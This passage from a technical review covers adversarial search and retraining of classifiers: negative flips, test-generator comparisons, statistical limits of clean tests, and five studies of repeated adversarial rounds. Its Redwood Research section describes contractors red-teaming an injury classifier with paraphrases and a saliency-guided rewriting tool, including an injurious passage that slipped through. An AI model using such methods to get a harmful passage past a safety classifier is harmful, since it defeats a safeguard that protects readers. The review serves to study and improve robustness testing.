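Some errors move for reasons unrelated to the generated cases. Yan and colleagues compared two networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If half of these differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong. A developer therefore needs a control classifier, retrained from new starting weights without the generated cases. If the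 control has 5.2% negative flips and the classifier trained on generated cases has 5.9%, the generated cases account for at most about 0.7 points. Several runs of each would show whether that difference is more than chance.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which studies classifiers that gain new classes, explains that when the margins between classes are narrow, a slight shift of the boundary can turn even confident, correct answers into errors.

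Training can also reduce the flips directly. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs, with extra weight on the images that network had classified correctly. In another experiment on ImageNet, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. A low flip rate is not enough by itself, since an exact copy of the old classifier would have no flips but would correct none of the old errors.

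Flips are harder to count on inputs found by search. A generator trained against the new f returns inputs that the new f gets wrong, and the old f may get many of them right even if it is no better overall. A fair comparison searches against both. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) do this with small perturbations of test images in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They attack each classifier separately and count a "robustness negative flip" when the attack fails against the old one but succeeds against the new one. They found such flips even when the new classifier was more robust overall. With a fixed generator, a developer could start both searches from the same random numbers and intended classes, give them equal budgets, and count the starts from which only the search against the new f succeeds.

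### How much the result depends on the search

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools, using a different classifier for each dataset. AdvGAN trains a generator to add small changes to images, and Sinvad searches the latent space of a generative model. DeepHunter makes many random changes to images, guided by which neurons they activate, while DeepFault alters images to excite neurons linked to earlier errors. For each dataset, the tools started from 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The table shows the percentage of these images from which each tool produced at least one apparent error.

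| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 99.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Sinvad | 89.0 | 52.3 | 100.0 |
| DeepHunter | 71.4 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| DeepFault | 1.0 | 90.0 | 42.6 |

Tested only with DeepFault, the MNIST classifier would have seemed almost flawless, but AdvGAN made it fail from nearly every starting image. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault found the most failures. These results strongly support testing with a different kind of generator and suggest counting a starting image as a failure if any of the tools succeeds on it. They also support the human audit, because Sinvad's perfect score on ImageNet came from invalid images, some of them completely black. Mzoughi and colleagues measured naturalness with an automatically computed distance instead of asking people, so some of the other apparent errors may not be real either.

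The error rate also depends on the denominator. DeepHunter found an error from 72.0% of the CIFAR-10 images it started from, but only 6.0% of the images it generated were misclassified. A before-and-after comparison has to use the same denominator.

The repeat search also has to use the same settings as the first. When Maryam and Biagiola searched for MNIST errors with an autoencoder and small initial steps, 4% of their starting images led to a failure. Making the steps ten times larger raised this to 100%, with the same classifier and autoencoder. With small steps, the search found 44 apparent failures using a diffusion model and 8 using a GAN, but people confirmed 6 of the diffusion model's failures and 5 of the GAN's.

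A search can also fail because of faulty software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises tests of 102 perturbation attacks. Each attack received an optimality score, which is 100% if the attack matches the best result from all attacks combined at every perturbation size. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Developers can check their search by running it on a classifier with known errors, perhaps one trained with a class of images deliberately mislabelled. If the search misses those errors, its failure to find errors in the new f is not evidence that f has improved.

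Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that a high robustness score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. They therefore combine attacks and increase the search budget in stages, from 4,000 to 8,000 and then 12,000 passes through the classifier per image. They chose the combinations on 17 defended classifiers and tested them on 13 others, where the average optimality score was within 0.4 points of the first group's. A generator search can be checked in a similar way, by continuing to increase the budget and seeing whether confirmed errors still rise. But optimality is measured relative to the attacks in the pool, so it misses any error that none of them can reach.

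Scionis and colleagues also show that a single setting can give the wrong ranking. When they varied the permitted perturbation size, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking under one measure of distance. The old and new f could also swap places as the search becomes harsher, so the comparison should cover several attack rates or step sizes.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a checklist from 2019 that recommends attacks adapted to the defence, a diverse set of attacks, and a check that each attack has converged. Retraining the generator, using a different one and raising the budget apply the same advice here. However, most of these comparisons use small changes to labelled images, so they are better evidence for how to design the tests than for what results to expect from a generator that produces new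 images.

### When fixing the corner is worth it

Suppose a corner region contains 0.1% of natural inputs, and f gets 90% of those wrong and 1.0% of the rest. Retraining cuts the corner's error rate to 10%, but the rate elsewhere rises to 1.2%.

| | Share of inputs | Error before | Error after | Errors per million inputs, before | Errors per million inputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 900 | 100 |
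| Rest | 99.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9,990 | 11,988 |
| All | 100% | 1.089% | 1.209% | 10,890 | 12,088 |

For every million inputs, retraining corrected 800 errors in the corner and added 1,998 elsewhere. An increase in the error rate elsewhere to about 1.08% would have been enough to cancel the gain.

The result also depends on how common the corner is. If the corner made up a share w of natural inputs, the total number of errors would fall when 0.8w exceeded 0.002(1 − w), or when w was above about 0.25%. Developers have to estimate w from natural inputs, because how often a generator produces images from the corner does not show how often they occur in use.

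Retraining may still be worthwhile if corner errors are more serious. If each counts as k errors elsewhere, retraining reduces the weighted total when 800k is greater than 1,998, or when k is above about 2.5. For example, if the corner consists of stop signs at night, and missing one is 100 times as serious as an ordinary error, the weighted total per million inputs falls from 99,990 to 21,988, although f makes more errors. This assumes that the new errors are ordinary ones, so developers should check a sample of them. They should also set k before they see the results, so that they can't choose a value that makes retraining look worthwhile.

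An ordinary test set could easily miss the change. In 10,000 natural inputs, we would expect about 109 errors before retraining and 121 afterwards. If 1% of the inputs flip between right and wrong, the standard error of that difference is about 10, so an increase of 12 could be chance. The set would also contain only about ten corner inputs. It is better to measure the corner's error rate separately, on extra cases chosen without looking at f's answers, and then combine it with the error rate on the remaining inputs, weighting each by its share of natural inputs.

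### What a clean test proves

Ruling out an error rate of ε with 95% confidence takes about 3/ε independent draws without a mistake, as the first section showed. If 3,000 draws contain no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 0.1%. One mistake raises that limit to about 0.16%.

The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the draws. After 3,000 clean draws from p, an error rate above 0.1% in use is unlikely, but f could still be wrong on every input in a region that holds 0.1% of natural inputs, because the sample has about a 5% chance of missing that region. After 3,000 clean draws from a generator, the bound covers only that generator's output. The draws must also be independent, which excludes near-copies from a collapsed generator and successive steps of a search. Testing ten versions of f and reporting only the clean one invalidates the confidence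 level.

If no input is more than c times as probable under p as under q, then err(p) is at most c times err(q). With c = 20, 3,000 error-free draws from q would limit err(p) to about 2%. But c is usually unknown for a generator network, and it is infinite if the generator never produces some kind of natural input.

### Why chosen inputs cannot replace random ones

A theorem about learning explains why developers still need natural data, however good the generator is. In *On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples*, a thesis that is partly joint work with Ron Rivest, Eisenberg (1992) considers a learner that can draw random labelled examples and also choose inputs and request their labels. The learning is distribution-free, meaning that the learner must achieve an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the natural distribution is. Eisenberg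 proves that the learner still needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random examples. For a class of rules of fixed complexity, choosing inputs therefore reduces the number of random examples needed by at most a constant factor.

The result covers any class in which every rule has others that differ from it on an arbitrarily small set of inputs. Thresholds on a line are one such class, and they show how the proof works:

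1. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5. The learner sees a finite number of examples, so there is another threshold, say 0.5001, such that the learner will almost certainly see no example between the two.
2. Pick a point w between them. Change the natural distribution by scaling it down to a total of 1 − ε and putting the remaining ε on w.
3. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of m random draws comes from the added weight on w. The learner then almost certainly sees nothing that distinguishes the two thresholds.
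4. The learner has to label w "positive" to succeed when the threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is really 0.5001, that label is wrong, and the error rate is at least ε.

The learner fails too often unless m, the number of random examples, is large enough to make (1 − ε)^m roughly as small as δ. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the inequality in the proof gives an m of about 2,900, close to the number of draws in a clean test with the same limits.

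In the first section, bisection located the threshold to within 0.001 after ten labels, but that example assumed that all inputs from 0 to 1 were equally likely, so a narrow gap had to have a small probability. Without that assumption, the last gap could contain a large share of natural inputs. Eisenberg shows that choosing inputs helps when the learner knows that the distribution is smooth, meaning that a region of size a has a probability of at most s times a. For a threshold, about log₂(s/ε) queries are then enough, or ten if s = 1 and ε = 0.001. Random examples alone would require about 750, even with δ at 5%. Developers have no guarantee of smoothness for photographs, which fill a tiny part of the space of possible images.

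*Information, prediction, and query by committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues) explains that constructed queries lack the information random examples carry about which inputs will come up later. In its example, two threshold problems each supply half of the natural inputs. A learner that keeps halving the possible range of the first threshold gains the maximum one bit of information from every query. But it learns nothing about the second problem, so if it guesses at random among the thresholds that fit its data, its error rate falls from 33% towards 17% and no further. A generator that keeps finding errors in one part of the input space can waste labels in the same way.

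Their remedy is a form of selective sampling, the method of Cohn and colleagues. For each natural input, the learner picks two rules at random from those that fit all the labels so far, and obtains a label only when they disagree. Freund and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of problems, the error rate then falls exponentially with the number of labels. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes and that one of the candidate rules is exactly right.

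A similar filter reduces the number of labels needed for the before-and-after comparison. Flips can occur only where the old and new f give different answers, so people need to label only those inputs. If the two classifiers differ on 1% of 100,000 unlabelled natural inputs, 1,000 labels are enough to count every flip. In the corner example, we would expect about 120 more errors after retraining, with a standard error of about 32, so the increase would be hard to mistake for chance. The method measures only the change in err(p), because it skips inputs on which the old and new f make the same mistake.

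## What repeated rounds of search and retraining have shown

Five studies from 2018 to 2022 come closest to testing whether repeated search reduces a classifier's errors or moves them to other inputs. None ran all six tests from the previous section, so each supports some outcomes and leaves others open. Only one retrained a generator network in separate rounds. In the three studies of text, people did most of the searching, so those results apply to generators only by analogy.

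### Thirty rounds on handwritten digits

In 2019, Dunn and colleagues tested whether an MNIST classifier f could learn to withstand their fine-tuned GAN. Each round went like this:

1. Reset the generator to its original state, in which it only drew realistic digits, and fine-tune it against the current f for 5,000 steps.
2. Generate 80,000 images, give each one its intended label, and add them to the images from all earlier rounds.
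3. Continue training f, with 30 passes over the whole collection, until it gives almost every image its recorded label.

The reset means the generator has to find f's errors again in each round, which makes this a fair test of f against a new search. In the first few rounds, fine-tuning raised the share of images that f got wrong to more than 80%. After 30 rounds the generator could still reach that share, although f had trained on 2.4 million generated images, or 40 for every image in MNIST's training set. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the generator kept finding kinds of digit that f had not been trained on, and that it is unlikely to run out of them because there are so few constraints on what it can produce.

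Training against the fixed-generator search of Song and colleagues worked much better, and f soon became robust to it. Some of the difference may come from how often f was updated rather than from the generator. Against the fixed generator, f trained for 300 steps on batches of 64 images, and each batch came from a search against f's current weights, so training could start correcting each new kind of error as soon as it appeared. By contrast, the fine-tuned generator was trained for 5,000 steps against a frozen f.

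f may have improved over the 30 rounds even though the success rate was still above 80% at the end. Suppose f has 1,000 separate pockets of error, each holding one natural input in a million, and each round closes one pocket without creating errors elsewhere. After 30 rounds, err(p) has fallen from 0.1% to 0.097%. A generator trained in round 31 can still put nearly all its output in one of the 970 remaining pockets. The success rate could also be this high if retraining had opened new pockets and raised err(p). Accuracy on ordinary test digits would help to distinguish these cases, but Dunn and colleagues do not report it for any round.

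### Could wrong labels explain the failures?

Nobody checked the labels in the retraining experiment. In the main experiment, people had confirmed the intended label for 80% of the images that a provably robust classifier misclassified. If the same rate held here, and f misclassified all 80,000 images in each round, about 16,000 labels per round would have been wrong, or nearly half a million after 30 rounds.

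That is a rough extrapolation because the settings also differed. The attack rate was 0.4 instead of 0.1, so the generator took an average of 1.5 steps for realism alone per attack step, instead of nine. This probably made wrong labels more common. But fine-tuning was also much shorter, at 5,000 steps instead of 45,000, which gave the generator less time to drift into drawing the wrong digit.

Another result suggests that the true number of wrong labels was lower. Dunn and colleagues took about 20,000 images aimed at the provably robust classifier and showed them to five other classifiers. One of these disagreed with the intended label on only 9.0% of the images, whereas an accurate classifier should have disagreed on about 20% if 20% of them showed a different digit. A rate of 9% would mean about 7,200 wrong labels per round. Of the images aimed at an ordinary classifier, people had rejected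 10%, but four of the five other classifiers disagreed with the intended label on less than 3%. Some of the human rejections may therefore have been careless answers or barely legible digits. The other classifiers may also have accepted some wrong labels, because they were trained on the same digits as the GAN and may respond to traces of the intended class that people cannot see.

Wrong labels in one round can create real errors for the next round to find. Even a small share of them could keep the search going, because f trained until it had learned almost all the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose the generator is asked for 3s but draws some plain 8s in an unusual style, and f learns to call them "3". If the generator is asked for an 8 in the next round and draws one in that style, f answers "3", which is a real error. People would have had to judge samples from early and late rounds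 to see whether this happened.

### When people agree with the classifier

An experiment from the year before shows how a search can keep succeeding after most of the real errors it could find are gone. Matyasko and Chau, in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, start from the idea that an image should confuse a network only if it would also confuse a person. Their attack takes a real digit and changes its pixels in steps until f assigns it to a chosen wrong class with high confidence. A second network, the critic, learns to tell these altered images from real images of that class.

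f is trained to label real digits correctly and also to make the attacks on it produce images that the critic accepts as real. If an attack changes f's answer from "1" to "7", the altered image should look like a 7, perhaps because it has gained a stroke at the top. f and the critic train together, batch by batch, as in the three-player GAN. The attack itself is a fixed procedure, so this is not a search with a trained generator.

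Matyasko and Chau then attacked the 10,000 MNIST test images and had one person label each result. The table gives percentages for a small convolutional network under four kinds of training.

| Training | Error on ordinary digits | People chose the attack's class | People kept the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64 | 2.5 | 96.5 |
| Adversarial training with small perturbations | 0.55 | 19.1 | 75.9 |
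| Widening the margin between classes | 0.54 | 81.8 | 13.2 |
| With the critic | 0.93 | 92.3 | 6.5 |

A tester who kept the original labels would have counted every altered image as an error by f. That count would have been almost entirely right for the ordinary network. For the network trained with the critic, however, people agreed with f on 92.3% of the images, because the attack had turned one digit into another and f had labelled the new digit correctly. Only 6.5% were clear errors.

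Something similar may have happened in the 30-round experiment, but the two classifiers learned different things from altered images. When an attack changed a digit, the critic pushed f towards the new class. Dunn and colleagues trained their classifier on the intended label whatever the image showed, so its training did less to make it agree with people.

The human test has limits. People labelled only images for which the attack had made f as confident in the wrong class as it had been in the right one, which takes a larger change than switching f's answer. When the answer had only just switched, f's confidence averaged 34% and the images looked ambiguous. The test also used the same attack as the training. With other attacks, Matyasko and Chau measured only how large a change was needed. The critic roughly doubled that size for the convolutional network.

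Training with the critic may have shifted some errors to ordinary digits. The convolutional network made 93 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits when trained with the critic and 64 when trained without it. A fully connected network improved from 146 mistakes to 118, but the other three robust training methods each reduced its mistakes to 90 or fewer.

This test cannot detect the opposite error, where people would change their answer and f would not, because it includes only images on which f changed its answer. Matyasko and Chau point out that a large perturbation can change the true label. For example, if an attack adds a top stroke to a 1, and f trains on the result with the label "1", f learns to ignore a stroke that makes the digit a 7. Attacks that add the stroke then stop working, so f seems more robust even though it has become worse at recognising 7s. The near-identical pairs in the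 previous section would reveal this error.

### Three rounds of attacks on an injury classifier

When people supply the labels, wrong intended labels cannot explain the remaining failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used human labels throughout *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and they wanted it to almost never accept a fourth sentence that introduced an injury to a character.

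They trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then ran three rounds, each with a different attack:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that f scored as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that f accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on f's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

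People labelled every passage before f trained on it. In the second round, they labelled 12,514 paraphrases that f had accepted as safe and found only 21% injurious. If the researchers had instead assumed that a paraphrase of an attack was also an attack, most of their new labels would have been wrong.

To measure the effect of the attacks, the researchers trained four classifiers. The first trained on no adversarial examples, and each later one added the examples from one more attack. They removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so all four trained on the same amount of data. Contractors then attacked the classifiers again. With the tool, the average time to find an error rose from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 minutes against the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44 minutes.

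Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether retraining had removed errors or only replaced them with new ones. Attacks aimed at the earlier classifiers mostly failed against the last one. Attacks aimed at the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the errors that contractors found in it were old errors that training had not corrected. These results suggest that the disagreement region shrank, at least among the inputs these attacks could find.

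Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of them injurious, the first and last classifiers each missed two injuries. Two misses are too few to show even a large improvement. Distinguishing a halving of the miss rate from chance would take about 24 misses by the first classifier, and therefore roughly 1.2 million labelled passages, if the two classifiers' misses were independent.

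The first and last classifiers both missed a vague remark about someone's "past life", and they differed on two other passages. The last classifier caught a mention of a dead character that the first had missed, but it missed a comment that someone had not looked well, which the first had caught. The researchers considered the dead character a clear injury and the comment open to other readings, so the change is an improvement. However, two passages are only weak evidence that the classifier got better.

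The classifier f missed few injurious passages partly because its threshold was extremely strict. It rejected any passage that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless ones. This had little effect on the quality of the stories, because the story generator could try again. If rejected text couldn't be regenerated, a classifier would have to use a looser threshold and might miss far more.

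### The later reassessment

In September 2022, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* wrote that the results were much weaker than the team had hoped and that the tone of its first announcement was too positive. (dmz is Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author.) A colleague using the rewriting tool had taken about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier f gave the passage a 0.10% chance of being injurious and let it through.

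f had also learned surprisingly little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites safe, although most of the rewrites were injurious. dmz attributes this to a small model and only about 6,000 examples. He suspects that much of the measured gain came from f learning to recognise signs that a passage came from an attack, and becoming warier of such passages without understanding injuries any better. This would be an improvement under q only.

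A strict threshold makes that explanation plausible. Suppose f gives an injurious rewrite a score of 0.1% before retraining and 1% afterwards. It now rejects the rewrite because 1% is above the threshold, even though that score still means the passage is almost certainly harmless. A small rise in the scores of anything that reads like a rewrite could make f reject thousands of passages this way.

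dmz suggests two changes to the search. The contractors' instructions had been to push f's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before. Rewarding them for blatant injuries would have given f examples of its worst errors. Many contractors also reused one simple trick, which they could do because f stayed the same for long periods. Frequent retraining in small batches might have forced them to look elsewhere. Once f had learned to recognise the signs of an attack, only passages without those signs would get past it, and training on these might teach it about injuries in general.

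An early estimate of the tool's value also proved too high. One contractor had found an error every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. In the larger test reported in the final version, the tool made contractors only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. A single attacker's time is clearly a poor measure of how robust a classifier is. dmz still guesses that the tool helps more when attackers are looking for blatant failures.

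### Twenty rounds with and without retraining

A study from 2021 did retrain frequently, and it has the best evidence that repeated rounds can help. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied a task in which f reads a paragraph and decides whether a second statement must be true if the paragraph is. They used only ten paragraphs, so that 20 rounds could cover a large part of what people might ask about them. Three separate groups of crowd workers wrote statements for training:

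- One group saw no model.
- One group tried to fool a model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 statements per round. Writers earned a bonus when a statement fooled the model, but only if other workers agreed with its label. At least three people labelled each statement. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept the statement only if four of the five agreed.

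Eight researchers wrote the test set of about 1,000 statements on the same ten paragraphs, without a model to fool. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best classifier. By round 20, the classifier trained on the third group's data was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the classifier trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy must therefore have been about 79%. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), and it arose even though the third group ended up with about 10% fewer usable statements than the first. But each of the third group's statements cost about twice as much.

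The second group makes it possible to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of searching at all. The clearest figures come from ALBERT, a different network that had played no part in the search. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it on each group's data:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on any group's data | 69.1% |
| Statements written with no model | 83.1% |
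| Statements written to fool a fixed model | 84.6% |
| Statements written to fool a retrained model | 85.8% |

Slightly more than half of the 2.7-point advantage over ordinary data came from having a model to fool, and the rest came from retraining it. The advantage carried over to ALBERT, a network with different weaknesses, so the search had found more than the quirks of one model. The advantage was smaller there, with 16% fewer errors instead of 26%.

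The data suggest that retraining helped because the third group adapted as the model improved. They fooled it less often, and their sentences became more complex from round to round, while the complexity of the other groups' sentences stayed about the same. The third group's statements were also less like one another, perhaps because people can think of a new trick when they notice that an old one has stopped working. In Zhu and Bento's image search, by contrast, successive rounds may have produced near-copies.

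The disagreement region shrank for questions about the ten paragraphs, but not measurably for the task in general. On two other datasets for the same task, HANS and part of MNLI, the classifiers trained on the three groups' data all did about as well as the original model.

### One round, assigned at random

A larger study from the same year found that adversarial questions could make a model worse. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to three groups, all of which wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. Because the workers didn't choose their groups, differences between the groups' questions come from the task rather than the kind of worker. The study had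 only one round, with no retraining between attacks.

For each model under attack, they compared three kinds of training data: questions that had fooled it, a random selection of questions from workers who were trying to fool it, and ordinary questions. They used the same number of each kind, both in total and for each passage. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a third model, when they added about 11,300 questions of each kind to 23,100 existing ones. The adversarial questions come from the workers who were trying to fool BERT. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over ten runs except in the first row.

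| Training data | Existing validation questions | Adversarial questions from another study | SQuAD | NewsQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 73.5 | 15.7 | 61.9 | 38.6 | 37.2 |
| Plus ordinary questions | 73.0 | 16.1 | 66.6 | 44.2 | 40.2 |
| Plus a random selection of attempts to fool BERT | 72.8 | 24.6 | 65.3 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| Plus only the attempts that succeeded | 72.6 | 25.2 | 58.2 | 33.9 | 43.3 |

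SQuAD, NewsQA and DROP are collections of questions that RoBERTa had not trained on, though DROP's makers also wrote it to defeat a model. Training on the successful attacks greatly improved scores on adversarial questions but lowered scores on SQuAD and NewsQA to below where they had started. The additions made almost no difference on the existing validation questions, which come from the same source as most of the training data. The validation result supports an improvement limited to q, while the lower SQuAD and NewsQA scores suggest that training only on successful attacks can create new errors.

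The adversarial questions did more harm when they were not mixed with the existing ones. A BERT model trained only on ordinary questions did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside collections than one trained only on adversarial questions. The same pattern mostly held for the other models.

In most of their comparisons, Kaushik and colleagues found that including unsuccessful attempts in the training data removed much of the damage and barely reduced performance on the adversarial questions. One possible explanation is the mix of questions. In the validation sets for the BERT attack, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random selection and 50 among the successful attacks. The model was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided them. Training only on successful attacks then gives a model few examples of a kind of question that is common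 elsewhere.

Wrong reference answers may be another reason. Kaushik and colleagues had people check only about a fifth of the questions, and discarded a worker's questions if too many of those checked were wrong. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model leaves a larger share of wrong reference answers than a random selection of attempts would, because nearly every question with a wrong reference answer counts as having fooled the model.

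### Which differences could explain the conflict

The table compares the five studies. "Ordinary inputs" means test inputs that nobody chose in order to fool a model.

| Study | Source of labels | Rounds | What the search could produce | Result against attacks | Result on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matyasko and Chau (2018) | Critic network, with people in the final test | None; joint training | Altered versions of real digits | Most remaining "errors" were not errors | Slightly worse for one network, better for another |
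| Dunn and colleagues (2019) | Intended label | 30 | Any digit the GAN could draw | New search still succeeded over 80% of the time | Not reported |
| Kaushik and colleagues (2021) | Question writers, with a fifth checked | 1 | Questions on 10,000 passages | Usually better | Unchanged at home, often worse elsewhere |
| Wallace and colleagues (2021) | Three to five people | 20 | Statements about ten paragraphs | Workers fooled the model less often | 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data |
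| Ziegler and colleagues (2022) | People | 3 | Almost any short passage | New errors took twice as long to find | No measurable change |

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the number of rounds explains the conflict between the two 2021 studies. Their first four rounds, in which ordinary data did best, support this. But by round 20, the group that attacked a fixed model had also produced significantly better training data than the group without a model, so the amount of data may matter as much as repeated retraining.

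The two studies also tested different things, so they conflict less than their headline results suggest. The 26% improvement is for new statements about the same ten paragraphs, and f had seen about 700 training statements for each paragraph. Kaushik and colleagues had about three adversarial questions per passage and tested on other collections. When Wallace and colleagues tested on other collections, their advantage disappeared too.

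A small space of inputs is also easier to cover. Twenty rounds may find most of the ways to mislead a model about ten paragraphs, but 30 rounds can leave many of the images a GAN can generate unexplored. A small search space may also be why the reward-model attack Adv-RM stopped succeeding after two rounds, since its generator could produce only some kinds of faulty answer.

f's initial error rate probably matters as well. The classifier trained on ordinary statements about the ten paragraphs was wrong on about a fifth of the test, so a useful set of examples could make a visible difference. In the three-player GAN experiment, which also reported a gain, f initially misclassified a sixth of its test signs. The injury classifier missed fewer than one injury in 1,000 before the search began, and the MNIST networks were wrong on about 1% of ordinary digits. For classifiers this accurate, ordinary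 test sets of the usual size can rule out serious damage from retraining but can hardly show that rare errors have become rarer.

Dunn and colleagues compare f with its earlier version, while both 2021 studies compare adversarial data with ordinary data. Adversarial data can improve a classifier and still help less than ordinary data would. In the RoBERTa results, adding a random selection of adversarial attempts raised the NewsQA score from 38.6 to 41.6, but adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 44.2. A developer who has to pay for labels needs the comparison with ordinary data, because the same money could buy labels for natural inputs.

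Label quality may explain why the results look worst for the one generator network that ran through separate rounds. The 26% improvement came from the study with the strictest checks, and the search that never slowed down used labels that nobody checked. However, these two studies also differ in almost every other way. To test this explanation, researchers could repeat the 30-round experiment with two copies of f, one trained on intended labels and the other on labels from several people. If fresh generators kept succeeding against the first copy but began to fail against the second, wrong labels would be the likely cause. Human labels for 80,000 images per round would be expensive, but Wallace and colleagues needed only 550 statements per round to see a difference.
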